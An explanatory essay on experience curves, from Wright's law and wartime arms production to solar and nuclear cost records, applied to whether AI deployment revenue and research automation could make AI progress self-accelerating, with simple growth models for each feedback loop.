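# Experience curves and whether deployment revenue makes AI progress self-accelerating

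## What an experience curve is and how it might apply to AI

An experience curve plots the cost of one unit of a product against the total number of units ever produced. For some products, the cost falls for decades, and solar panels are the standard example. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts their price at $106 per watt of capacity in 1976 and $0.38 in 2019, while the world's total installed capacity grew from 0.3 to about 579,000 megawatts. The usual explanation is a loop in which makers find cheaper ways to build panels as they build more, lower prices make panels worth buying for more purposes, and the extra sales give makers more panels to learn from.

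AI companies describe something similar. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) is a business case written by the chief financial officer of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. It argues that computing power, or "compute", yields better models, better models win users, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". OpenAI had about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2023 and about 1.9 in 2025. Over the same period, its run-rate revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. These figures show that compute and revenue grew together, but not which drove which.

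The question for AI is whether deployment (putting systems into use) pays for the next improvement or helps developers learn how to make it, and whether this speeds up progress.

### Wright's law

Many writers merge the experience curve with a claim about its shape. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) keeps them apart, which is useful. The experience curve is the data, whatever they look like. Wright's law is the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

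C = aX^(−b)

Here C is the unit cost, X is cumulative production, a is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how steeply cost falls. Doubling X multiplies C by 2^(−b), so every doubling cuts the cost by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017) calls this fraction by its usual name, the learning rate.

At a learning rate of 20%, 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Ten doublings of cumulative production multiply the cost by 0.8 ten times, which leaves about 11% of the original cost. But ten doublings require cumulative production to grow about a thousandfold, and the last doubling alone takes as many units as all earlier production combined.

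Cumulative shipments of solar panels doubled ten times between the end of 2003 and the end of 2025, from 3.1 to 3,178 gigawatts, according to the industry's annual technology roadmap, ITRPV (2026). The roadmap estimates a learning rate of 26% for 1976–2025 and a latest price of $0.09 per watt. Our World in Data uses 20%, an average across older studies, though its price and capacity figures imply about 24%. An endnote on the page gets 19.3% from those figures because it mistakenly uses the proportional price change per doubling, 0.31, as the exponent b, which is 0.39. Small differences in the rate compound, so after ten doublings the price falls to 11% of its starting level at a 20% rate and to 5% at a 26% rate.

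The law is named after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright. In 1936, Wright found that the labour hours needed for the Nth airframe fell as N^(−1/3), or about 21% per doubling of cumulative output (Geanakoplos, *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*). The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into the theory of economic growth in 1962. Earlier growth models had treated technology as improving with time, whereas Arrow tied improvement to experience. The Boston Consulting Group coined the term "experience curve" in 1966. The firm compared semiconductor prices with the industry's accumulated output and found that some fell by about 25% per doubling after inflation (Henderson, *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)*). The new name distinguished the curve, which covered overall cost, from the older "learning curve", which covered only direct labour.

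### Does cost follow production or the calendar?

The main alternative to Wright's law is a time trend, in which a technology improves at a steady rate per year regardless of how much is produced. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) generalises Moore's law to any technology whose cost falls exponentially with time, and calls such progress "inexorable".

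Wright's law and a time trend can be very hard to tell apart. Suppose the learning rate is 20% and cumulative production doubles every two years. Cost then falls by 20% every two years, or about 10.6% a year, and a time trend of 10.6% a year fits the same data equally well. Their forecasts differ only when production stops growing at a steady exponential rate. That may be happening now in solar, where manufacturers shipped 703 gigawatts in 2024 and 706 in 2025. If shipments stay at that level, the next doubling of the cumulative total will take about four and a half years and the one after it about nine. Prices should then fall more slowly if Wright's law holds, but at the same rate as before if the time trend does.

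Whether costs fall with time or with production matters to anyone who can change how much of a technology is deployed. If they fall only with time, neither subsidising early sales nor restricting sales changes how soon the technology improves. If they fall with production, both do. Arrow, in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962, reprinted 1971), wrote that trend projections are "basically a confession of ignorance" and, worse in practice, "are not policy variables". Energy officials adopted the production view, and by the late 1990s the International Energy Agency was promoting experience curves as a way to size "learning investments" in new technologies, according to Phenomenal World (2023). In AI, those who can change deployment include developers deciding whether to release a model and governments considering limits on one. Whether extra production causes costs to fall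 or only accompanies the fall is an empirical question.

### What goes into AI progress

A solar factory makes one product, whereas AI progress depends on several inputs. A feedback loop driven by customers could affect some of those inputs but not others.

Compute has three main uses. Training compute is used to make a model for release, by processing enormous quantities of text and other data and adjusting the model's internal settings in response. Inference compute runs the finished model for users, so it grows as they use the model more. Research compute covers all development work, including both experiments and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments took the other 90%.

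AI developers use specialised chips both to serve customers and to run experiments, and a chip serving customers is unavailable for experiments. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that the computing performance a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. Training compute for the leading language models has grown much faster, about fivefold a year since 2020, because developers also use more chips at once and train for longer.

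Algorithmic efficiency improves when researchers find methods that reach a given level of performance with less compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it has improved by a factor of 700 since 2019, based on the compute needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an OpenAI model from that year, on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The remaining inputs are data and researchers. Their paper cites an estimate that total staff at the leading developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

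AI companies can use revenue to buy chips, data and researchers' time directly, but they can improve algorithmic efficiency only by paying for people and experiments that might lead to improvements.

Training also has its own learning curve, which is easy to mistake for an industry's experience curve. Researchers have found that a model's error falls as a power of its size and of the data and compute used to train it, a pattern they call scaling laws. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, likens this to Wright's curve "with tokens in place of aircraft", tokens being the fragments of text that a model processes. The mathematics is similar, but the error would fall just as much if a laboratory trained the model and never sold anything. Novikov also shows that different mechanisms can generate curves of the same shape. A power law in AI data is therefore weak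 evidence for a feedback loop that depends on customers.

### Cheaper and better are different outcomes

People use "AI progress" to mean that the same task, done equally well, costs less than it did last year. They also use it to mean that some model can do what no model could do before.

Solar's experience curve tracks only cost, because a watt of capacity in 2025 is the same good as a watt in 1976. Nagy and colleagues included a technology in their database only if its unit had kept the same function over the period. AI has no such natural unit. Companies often price their models by the token, but a token from a 2026 model may be part of far better work than a token from a 2020 model. To draw anything like an experience curve for AI, an analyst first has to hold performance fixed, for instance at a given score on a benchmark (a standard test).

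Spending at the frontier can rise even as the price of a given level of performance falls quickly. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell very fast, yet much of the progress in top scores came from models that cost more to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the same pattern over time, in which a new, hard task is expensive when a model can first do it, and the cost of that level of capability then drops quickly.

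Even if AI prices followed an experience curve perfectly, that would not show whether the best models are improving faster. Prices and frontier progress do affect each other, though. Cheaper models reach more users and can bring in more revenue, some of which can pay for the next frontier model.

### Four loops

The production loop is the one in the solar example. Producers learn to cut costs as they make more, and lower prices raise output. In AI the output is mostly answers and completed tasks, and a company serving hundreds of millions of people has both the incentive and the experience to find cheaper ways of running its models. Chipmaking can have a production loop too.

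In the use loop, more use gives developers data and operating experience, which they use to improve the system, and the better system attracts more use. For example, a developer might notice that its coding assistant keeps failing on a certain type of software project and train the next version on such cases. Arrow concluded from earlier research that learning comes from solving new problems, and that repeating old ones teaches little. If the same is true of AI, the millionth request for the same recipe adds almost nothing, and the variety of use matters more than the volume.

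In the revenue loop, better AI earns more revenue, which buys more computing power, which yields better AI. This works even if AI firms learn nothing from their customers. Cunningham and colleagues model the loop with economic output as the step between capabilities and added compute. They note that "output" can mean a whole country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm. Investors often put in money before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) traces the investment boom to the users and revenue that followed ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Within a year, AI-related sales at the chip designer Nvidia had more than quadrupled.

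In the research-automation loop, better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes an early form, in which AI systems help researchers write code, analyse papers and generate training data, and considers a later one, in which they handle the whole cycle from research question to new model. Customers play no part in either form. The deployment is internal, meaning that the developer's own staff use the system, and it need never go on sale. In July 2026, as Cunningham and colleagues note, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running AI models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

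A developer with no customers could sustain the research-automation loop for as long as someone paid for the chips. In practice, this loop overlaps with the deployment-revenue loop, because sales revenue helps to buy the chips on which a company's AI systems do research. When such a company improves quickly, we can't tell from that alone how much its customers contributed.

### Self-accelerating growth

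Friar writes of OpenAI's loop that "the cycle compounds", which is a weaker claim than saying it accelerates. By Friar's figures, OpenAI's compute roughly tripled from 2023 to 2024 and again from 2024 to 2025. This growth is exponential, so the amount added each year increases while the growth rate stays about the same.

Growth is self-accelerating when the loop makes the growth rate rise with no outside push. For example, if the loop causes something to double in twelve months, then in nine, then in less than seven, its growth is self-accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues, who call this self-sustaining acceleration, give a precise test for technology, which holds every outside input fixed, such as the number of human researchers, and looks at how the growth rate changes as the technology improves. If the rate falls, progress fizzles out. If it stays exactly constant, which is a knife-edge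 case, growth is exponential. If it rises, growth is self-accelerating. The outcome depends on how strongly each link in the loop responds to the one before.

The condition about outside pushes excludes much that looks like acceleration. If investors double their funding because interest rates have dropped, progress may well speed up, but the loop didn't cause the speedup. A single invention can also raise the pace once. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without that ability improved by 6 points a year. The faster pace has held steady since then on the index's own scale, whereas a self-accelerating loop would have kept raising it.

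## What energy and wartime industry show about cause and effect

A feedback loop through customers can speed up progress only if extra production, or the revenue from it, makes a product cheaper or better. An experience curve alone can't establish that. Much of the best evidence on cause and effect comes from energy technologies, which have some of the longest cost records, and from American arms factories in the Second World War, where conditions came unusually close to an experiment.

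### Why a good fit proves little

Suppose a product's cost falls at a steady rate each year for reasons that have nothing to do with how much anyone makes, and suppose cumulative production also happens to grow at a steady rate:

C = C₀e^(−mt) and X = X₀e^(gt)

Here t is time in years, m is the rate at which cost falls and g is the rate at which cumulative production grows. Solving the second equation for t and substituting the result into the first gives

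C = C₀(X/X₀)^(−m/g)

This is Wright's law with b = m/g. It fits perfectly, even though we assumed that nobody learned anything from production. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the relation b = m/g is now called Sahal's identity.

Real data fit this pattern. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues studied 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). The price of solar modules fell at a continuous rate of 12.1% a year, while cumulative production grew at 31.8%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives 0.38, the same exponent as fitting Wright's law directly, which corresponds to a learning rate of 23%. Nagy and colleagues had already run this check on 62 technologies and found that the two numbers nearly matched in case after case.

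The identity can also produce nonsense. The entry for American milk tracks a measure of performance instead of cost, which improved by 2% a year while cumulative production grew by 0.7%. The fitted exponent is 2.6, mainly because milk output grows so slowly. Taken literally, it implies that doubling all the milk ever produced would cut the "cost" by 83%.

### Cheaper goods also sell more

Lower costs can also cause higher output. If a product gets cheaper for some outside reason, people buy more of it, and the extra output then looks like the reason for the lower cost. In an extreme case, producers learn nothing from production, and demand grows only because prices fall, rising 3% for every 1% drop in price. Cumulative production eventually grows three times as fast as cost falls. Wright's law then fits with an exponent of one third, a learning rate of about 21%, close to the 20% usually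 quoted for Wright's airframes.

The economist William Nordhaus put both problems into one small model. Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, argued that estimated learning rates are generally too high. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate the model, which comes down to two equations when everything grows steadily:

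f = m + bg and g = d + εf

Cost falls at rate f, partly through outside progress m and partly through experience, whose true strength is b. Production grows at rate g, partly because demand would have grown by d anyway and partly because lower prices attract buyers. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Anyone who fits Wright's law to the results measures f/g, which works out as

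f/g = (m + bd)/(d + εm)

This equals b only if there is no outside progress. With outside progress, the estimate is too high whenever bε is below 1, which steady growth in the model already requires.

The error can be large. If the true learning rate is 10% (b = 0.15), outside progress is 4% a year, demand grows 10% a year and the elasticity is 1, the fitted exponent is 0.39, which corresponds to a learning rate of 24%. A government relying on that estimate would expect four more doublings of production to cut the cost by two thirds, but they would cut it by about one third. Nordhaus warned of this kind of mistake in the models economists use to choose among energy technologies. These models will favour whichever technology has the most inflated learning rate.

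Even with a time trend in the regression, it is hard to separate the effect of cumulative production from that of time if both grow steadily, because they are then almost the same variable. Small changes in the method can produce very different estimates. Nordhaus found that learning rates did not hold up when he changed the specification.

### What forecasting tests can and can't settle

If production drives cost, knowing about production should improve cost forecasts. Nagy and colleagues tested this by hindcasting. They fitted each law to the data before a past date, forecast the later costs and measured the error. Their records covered between 10 and 39 years for each technology. Wright's law did best, but a time trend was close behind. The differences in error between laws were about a tenth as large as those between technologies, so accuracy depended far more on the technology than on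 the law used.

Nagy and colleagues also tested a law based on annual output alone, which would fit if costs fell only through economies of scale (the savings from producing in larger volumes at once). It did worse at short horizons, so cumulative output seems to contain some information that annual output lacks. Nordhaus's combination of Wright's law and a time trend fitted past data well but forecast badly. Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison and saw its failure as a sign that it is hard to separate learning from outside progress.

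Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, forecast costs without using production data. In their model, the logarithm of cost changes each year by an average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They estimated the average from five yearly changes and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. The expected squared error grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m, where m here is the number of yearly changes used and τ is the number of years ahead. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. The formula described the errors well across very different industries, so a forecaster can estimate the likely error of a cost forecast without production data.

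Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed a statistically significant improvement. The 13 they removed included nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. That made sense for studying how improving technologies improve, but a planner can't use the results to predict whether a new technology will improve.

Lafond and colleagues then gave Wright's law a large advantage. They let it use the true future path of cumulative production, which no real forecaster would know, and it still beat the time trend only slightly. (They note that an earlier comparison, by Alberth in 2008, had found Wright's law vastly superior.)

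Their explanation is that cumulative production is a running total, so it smooths out the ups and downs of yearly output. If output grows by 10% a year on average, and its growth typically differs from that average by 10 percentage points, growth in the running total typically differs from its own average by only about 2 points. When experience grows that steadily, its effect is hard to separate from the effect of time passing. A precise estimate requires experience to grow unevenly, which it rarely does in peacetime.

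None of this matters much for forecasting business as usual, and Lafond and colleagues recommend the time trend for that purpose because it is simpler and just as good. But someone who plans to change production cannot rely on the historical fit to predict the effect.

### American arms production, 1940–1945

In the Second World War, demand changed for reasons largely unrelated to price. American defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, then production levelled off and fell. Armies ordered what they needed to fight, and an official review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Price was one of twelve criteria for placing contracts in 1940, but it was not among the three that replaced them in March 1942. Falling costs could therefore hardly have caused the boom in output.

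Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give the example of the M-20, an armoured car that Ford began making in May 1943. Output reached 400 a month by September and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car fell throughout. If economies of scale alone explained the decline, labour per car should have risen again when output fell. The continued decline is consistent with an experience curve, because cumulative output was still rising.

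They assembled three datasets. The first has 152 monthly series of labour hours per unit, mostly for aircraft plants. The second gives early and late unit costs for 523 products, from a formerly classified handbook that Greenwald found in the National Archives. The third consists of price indices for War Department contracts. They then regressed changes in cost on changes in cumulative production, with a constant to capture progress that would have happened anyway.

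The researchers also had to guess how much experience manufacturers had before the war. American factories made about 60,000 aircraft before the war and about 300,000 during it, so for every model the researchers added prior experience equal to a fifth of that model's wartime output.

The results are below, with the exponents converted into learning rates.

| Data | Learning rate without a time trend | Learning rate with a time trend | Share of the cost decline due to experience |
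|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours: aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs: 523 products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices: seven categories | 12% | 7% | 46% |

Overall, they attribute about half of the decline to experience and the rest to outside progress. The journal version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), likewise finds that the two contributed in "roughly similar proportions".

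This is the best evidence available that making more of something lowers its cost, but the three results are not equally solid. The result for labour hours holds under nearly every change of method. The result for contract prices is weaker. Allowing each category its own time trend made the effect of experience vanish, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out the original estimate. Experience and time also remained most closely correlated in the contract price data, at 86%, so even the war did not fully separate them there.

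Labour hours have a different weakness, because they can also fall when workers get better machines. Thompson's 2001 study of Liberty cargo ships found that new capital explained much of what earlier economists had attributed to learning. Mishina's 1999 study found that productivity at the Seattle plant making B-17 bombers stopped rising when output was scaled back, the opposite of what happened with the M-20. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that this finding doesn't hold in their wider data.

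Besides practice, "experience" in these regressions includes anything else that grows with a product's cumulative output, such as research aimed at that product, for which the researchers had no monthly data. Wartime factories also mostly made fixed designs in large numbers, whereas AI models and many of the products that governments now hope to make cheaper go through one design after another.

The study partly supports Nordhaus. In all three datasets the learning rate drops once the regression includes a time trend, in the second by almost half, so he was right that omitting the trend overstates the learning rate. But the rate doesn't drop to zero, and for most individual products in the labour data it barely changes. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer think Nordhaus's estimates were so unstable because output in many of his series grew almost exponentially. If they're right, his objection is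 a reason not to estimate learning rates from peacetime data, but it isn't evidence against learning itself.

Other economists have responded by adding variables. Söderholm and Sundqvist found in 2007 that adding a time trend often greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience. But when the regressions also included research spending, the trend tended to absorb the effect of research and leave the effect of experience fairly stable, so it is important to know what research contributed.

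### Inside the solar curve

A regression leaves out the engineering details that determine a solar module's cost. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) modelled them in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, using an equation for cost in terms of things an engineer can measure, such as how much silicon the module uses, what share of sunlight it converts and how large the factory is. They then worked out how much each change contributed to the fall in cost. Many changes happened at once and multiplied one another's effects, so adding up their separate effects would give the wrong total. Their method instead divides the combined effect among the changes.

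Module costs fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. Some of the inputs to the equation changed like this:

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sunlight converted | 8% | 13% | 15.2% |
| Silicon price per kilogram | $126 | $36 | $26 |
| Wafer thickness (thousandths of a millimetre) | 500 | 300 | 180 |
| Output without defects | 75% | 86% | 95% |
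| Typical factory, megawatts a year | 1 | 13.3 | 1,000 |

Higher efficiency accounted for almost 25% of the decline in solar module costs between 1980 and 2012, more than any other single factor. A more efficient module produces more watts from the same glass, silicon and labour, so each watt costs less.

Kavlak and colleagues then attributed these changes to the activities that caused them. Research and development, public and private together, contributed the most over the whole period. Economies of scale became much more important after 2001, when they contributed almost as much as research. Learning by doing, meaning improvements that staff make during routine production, contributed less than either. MIT News's article on the study gives the example of better production processes that reduce the number of defective cells.

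Economies of scale mattered more after 2001 because factories grew much faster. In the model, labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment costs per module fall with the 0.27 power of factory output. The typical factory's output rose from about 17,000 modules a year in 1980 to 81,000 in 2001, which by that rule cuts these costs by about a third. By 2012 it had reached 3.35 million a year, which cuts them by more than a further 60%.

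Kavlak and colleagues say that policies that expanded the market played a key role in the falling cost of solar power. These policies worked mostly by giving firms a reason to pay for research and build large factories, and to a lesser extent through practice on the production line. The chemical industry looks similar. According to Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, Sinclair and colleagues found in 2000 that cost tracked cumulative production most closely for products on which the firm had run research projects to improve the process. Such research is more profitable when the product will sell in large volumes.

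So what economists call a learning curve may owe much of its slope to something closer to the revenue loop than to learning. Only practice strictly requires past production. Scale depends on the current size of the market, so a newcomer with enough money can build a large factory without having made the first million modules. Research can continue without sales if a government or an investor pays for it.

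Ouassou, Straus and colleagues (2021), in *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization*, describe the usual way to separate research from production, which is to give each its own exponent:

C = C₀(x/x₀)^(−b₁)(y/y₀)^(−b₂)

where x is cumulative production and y is research spending. A curve with production alone credits production with everything research achieved. They call this "mainly a philosophical issue" for as long as production and research rise together, because the simple curve still forecasts well. It stops being philosophical once someone changes one without the other, for example by restricting sales while research goes on. They add that much of solar's historical improvement came from the semiconductor industry, in which case no amount of experience with solar panels accounts for it.

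### Nuclear power and costs that rise

Nuclear power and solar cells came into practical use at about the same time. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and a satellite carried solar cells in 1958. According to Farmer and Lafond, the price of a watt of solar capacity then fell by a factor of about 2,330 by 2013, while the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants varied widely but generally rose two- or threefold. For several decades, experts' forecasts of nuclear costs in the United States were too low by a factor of about three.

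Some economists call this "negative learning", which is misleading if it suggests that builders got worse with practice. A later reactor might have to meet stricter safety rules than an earlier one, so the two aren't quite the same product, and a curve of unit costs can't show what it would have cost to build the old design again. Practice may have saved builders money that they then had to spend on meeting new requirements.

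Coal plants went through a milder version of this despite decades of experience. Construction costs per kilowatt fell from 1902 to 1970 and then rose until 1990, at least partly because of pollution controls, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future*.

The escalation in nuclear costs also varied by country. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) points to evidence from South Korea that costs can fall when learning stays within one country's industry. The American record refutes the idea that deployment reliably makes a technology cheaper, but it doesn't show how much cheaper reactors could have become under other conditions.

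### Why parts of one technology learn at different rates

Atouife and Jenkins examine water electrolysis, which uses electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. A plant has three main cost components. The first is the stack, a modular, factory-made unit where the water is split. The second is supporting equipment, such as compressors and tanks. The third is engineering, procurement and construction, which includes design, permits and site work.

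They expect the electrolyser stack to behave most like a solar module, since an improvement in a factory benefits buyers everywhere. Construction depends on local labour, permits and competition, so a crew's experience in one country may do little for a project in another. In rooftop solar, modules trade on a world market, but permits, sales and installation still cost much more in the United States than in Germany or Australia. Supporting equipment could follow either pattern, depending on how far suppliers standardise it. The stack accounts for less than half of a plant's capital cost, so the cost of hydrogen will depend more on these other parts, which improve more slowly.

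Even stacks may not all share one curve. The two main commercial types use different materials and different factories, and one of them needs platinum and iridium. If customers bought only the other type, a model with a single shared curve would still show the platinum and iridium type becoming cheaper, even though nobody was making it. Trade barriers could also give Chinese and Western manufacturers separate curves. Atouife and Jenkins show that several defensible structures lead to very different forecasts. They do not claim to know which is right, and they recommend running more than one.

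The arithmetic of mixed parts is unforgiving. Ouassou and colleagues give a simple version, in which a fraction α of the original cost falls with experience and the rest stays put:

C = C₀[(1 − α) + α(x/x₀)^(−b)]

If only half of the original cost can fall, ten doublings at a learning rate of 20% leave 55% of the total, compared with 11% if all of it can fall. The first doubling cuts the total by 10% and the tenth by little more than 2%, because by then the part that can still fall is a small share of the total. Ouassou and colleagues cite an estimate of this effect within a single electrolysis cell. One set of components, with a learning rate of 18%, shrinks from 51% of the cell's cost to 24% once producers have made a thousand times as many cells. A learning rate measured early in a technology's life will therefore tend to overstate how quickly its cost falls later.

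### Where deployment has lowered costs

The successes tend to be standardised units that factories produce in large numbers, such as solar modules and the lithium-ion battery packs that Atouife and Jenkins mention. Nuclear plants and the construction side of electrolysis, by contrast, are large projects tied to a site. An AI data centre has features of both, with mass-produced chips inside a building that needs its own land, permits and power connection.

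Repetition matters as well as volume. The B-17's design settled after the first 134 of the 6,981 aircraft in Mishina's study, and later versions made only small changes to accommodate new weapons, so what workers learned on one bomber applied to the next. Ford cited design changes as one reason its purpose-built bomber factory near Detroit was slow to reach full speed. Serving a finished AI model to millions of users is similarly repetitive, but developing its successor mostly isn't. The effect of experience varied widely even among wartime products, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer would expect stimulating demand to work only for products with a favourable record.

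The remaining condition concerns inputs. Solar manufacturers used less silicon per module and also paid less per kilogram. Coal plants came to use less fuel per unit of electricity, but their fuel did not get steadily cheaper. The earliest plants turned less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity, and by the 1960s the American average had reached 32–34%, where it stayed. After that, the cost of fuel depended mostly on the price of coal, which had fluctuated for more than a century with no downward trend. Cheaper plants could lower the total cost of electricity for a while, but never below the cost of the coal they burned.

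## When a feedback loop speeds itself up: the mathematics

The wartime records suggest that making more of a product can lower its cost. The production loop speeds itself up only if lower costs also bring in enough new sales. We can work out how many sales are enough by combining Wright's law with a rule for how buyers respond to price.

### The production loop

Suppose that unit cost follows Wright's law, that producers pass every saving on to their customers, and that yearly sales depend only on price:

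C = aX^(−b) and dX/dt = sC^(−e)

Here dX/dt is the rate at which cumulative production X grows, which is the same thing as yearly sales, and s sets the size of the market. The exponent e is the price elasticity, written ε in Nordhaus's model. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

dX/dt = kX^(be)

where k = sa^(−e). Dividing both sides by X gives the growth rate of cumulative production, kX^(be−1). As X grows, this rate falls if be is below 1, stays constant if be is exactly 1 and rises if be is above 1.

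The reason is that each doubling of cumulative production takes twice as many units as the one before. If lower prices exactly double yearly sales in the meantime, the next doubling takes just as long. If sales less than double, it takes longer, and if they more than double, it takes less time. In this table, all three loops start with cumulative production growing at 20% a year:

| be | First doubling | Second | Third | Tenth |
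|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.1 years | 5.9 years | 8.3 years | 94 years |
| 1 | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 1.5 | 2.9 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years | 7 weeks |

In the bottom row, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. At that point, cumulative production in the equation becomes infinite, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. In general, the singularity occurs after 1/[(be − 1)g₀] years, where g₀ is the starting growth rate.

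The loop accelerates only if the elasticity e is greater than 1/b. At a learning rate of 20%, b is 0.32, so e must exceed 3.1. At ITRPV's 26% for solar panels it must exceed 2.3, and at 10% it must exceed 6.6. These thresholds are high. With an elasticity of 3.1, halving the price multiplies unit sales by 8.6 and total spending by more than four.

### Growth below the threshold

A loop below the threshold can still make an industry grow faster, provided that something else keeps demand growing. Suppose that at any given price, sales would rise by g a year because incomes are rising or people are finding new uses for the product. Once growth settles down, production grows at some steady rate G. Costs then fall at rate bG, which adds beG to the growth of sales. So G = g + beG, and therefore

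G = g/(1 − be)

This is Nordhaus's model without outside progress in technology. With a learning rate of 20%, an elasticity of 1.5 and outside demand growth of 10% a year, the product be is 0.48 and production grows at about 19% a year. Costs fall by about 6% a year, compared with 3% if buyers ignored the price. The loop nearly doubles the industry's growth rate, but that rate is constant, so the growth isn't self-accelerating. If outside demand stops growing, the industry slows down as in the top row of the table.

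The multiplier is very sensitive near the threshold. With an elasticity of 3, the loop multiplies outside growth by 29 if the learning rate is 20%, but by only 1.8 if it is 10%. Overestimating the learning rate, the error Nordhaus warned of, could therefore make a loop that modestly amplifies growth look nearly explosive.

Steady exponential growth is therefore poor evidence for a loop with be = 1, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Outside growth, whether or not the loop amplifies it, is a more likely cause. Long records are often not exactly exponential. Farmer, Gonzales and colleagues examined six trends in information technology, five of which go back to the nineteenth century, and rejected exponential growth in every case. Departing from an exponential doesn't establish a feedback loop either, because the growth of outside demand and funding can also speed up or slow down.

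### The revenue loop

In the revenue loop, progress depends on what a developer spends. Economists usually model research with an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's work in 1995. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the economy by the research group Epoch AI, uses it for both chips and software:

growth rate of A = kI^m × A^(−d)

Here A is capability, I is yearly spending on improving it, and k is a constant. The exponent m measures how strongly progress responds to spending, and d measures how much harder progress becomes as A rises. According to Cunningham and colleagues, evidence from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors points to a clearly positive d, so steady progress has required ever more research.

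To close the loop, suppose that better AI brings in more money to spend, with I rising in proportion to A^n. Then

growth rate of A = kA^(mn−d)

Growth accelerates only if mn exceeds d. For example, if m is 0.5 and d is 1, n must exceed 2, which means each doubling of capability must more than quadruple spending. Growth is exponential when mn equals d and slows when mn is smaller.

The production loop is a special case. Here A is the number of units a dollar buys, so it rises as cost falls. Yearly sales replace spending, so m = 1 and n = e. Progress gets harder because each further doubling of experience takes more units, which gives d = 1/b. The condition mn > d then becomes e > 1/b, as before.

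A loop below the threshold also amplifies growth in outside funding. If investors increase spending by h a year for reasons unrelated to capability, the growth rate settles at mh/(d − mn), compared with mh/d without the loop. A developer with generous backers could therefore show fast, steady progress, some of it due to customers, while still far from self-acceleration.

### What the symbols would be measured by

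| Symbol | Meaning | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|
| A | Capability | Algorithmic efficiency, or an index of benchmark scores |
| I | Spending on progress | Yearly research budget, corrected for changes in the price of chips and labour |
| m | Response of progress to spending | Progress by similar teams with different budgets |
| d | Growing difficulty | How fast progress slows when the budget stays the same |
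| n | Response of spending to capability | Change in revenue or new investment after a model improves |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of m to d, so we don't need to measure them separately, which would take experiments that developers haven't published. If capability and spending have both grown at steady rates, then m times the growth rate of spending must equal d times the growth rate of capability, since otherwise progress would have sped up or slowed down. So m/d is the growth rate of capability divided by the growth rate of spending. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the same inference for automated research, where an explosion follows if algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them. Its objection is that some research has to happen in sequence, so many AI researchers suddenly working at once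 may achieve less than the historical ratio implies.

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. In that case, the revenue loop accelerates if a 1% gain in capability brings in more than 1% extra spending. As with Sahal's identity, this ratio can be calculated for any two steady growth rates, but it is meaningful only if the inputs caused the progress.

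The difficulty with n is that AI developers pay for much of their research with investors' money. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that n could cover new investment as well as revenue. The loop then depends partly on what investors expect, and n may change quickly if they lose confidence.

The scale used to measure A also matters. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose testing for runaway growth directly, by measuring the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. A value that stays above 1 indicates runaway growth. They treat scales that differ only by an added constant as interchangeable, which is correct for deciding whether capability becomes infinite but wrong for this test. For example, an index that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 is growing at a constant 10%. Subtracting 90 from each score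 changes the growth rates to 100% and then 55%, so the same progress seems to be slowing.

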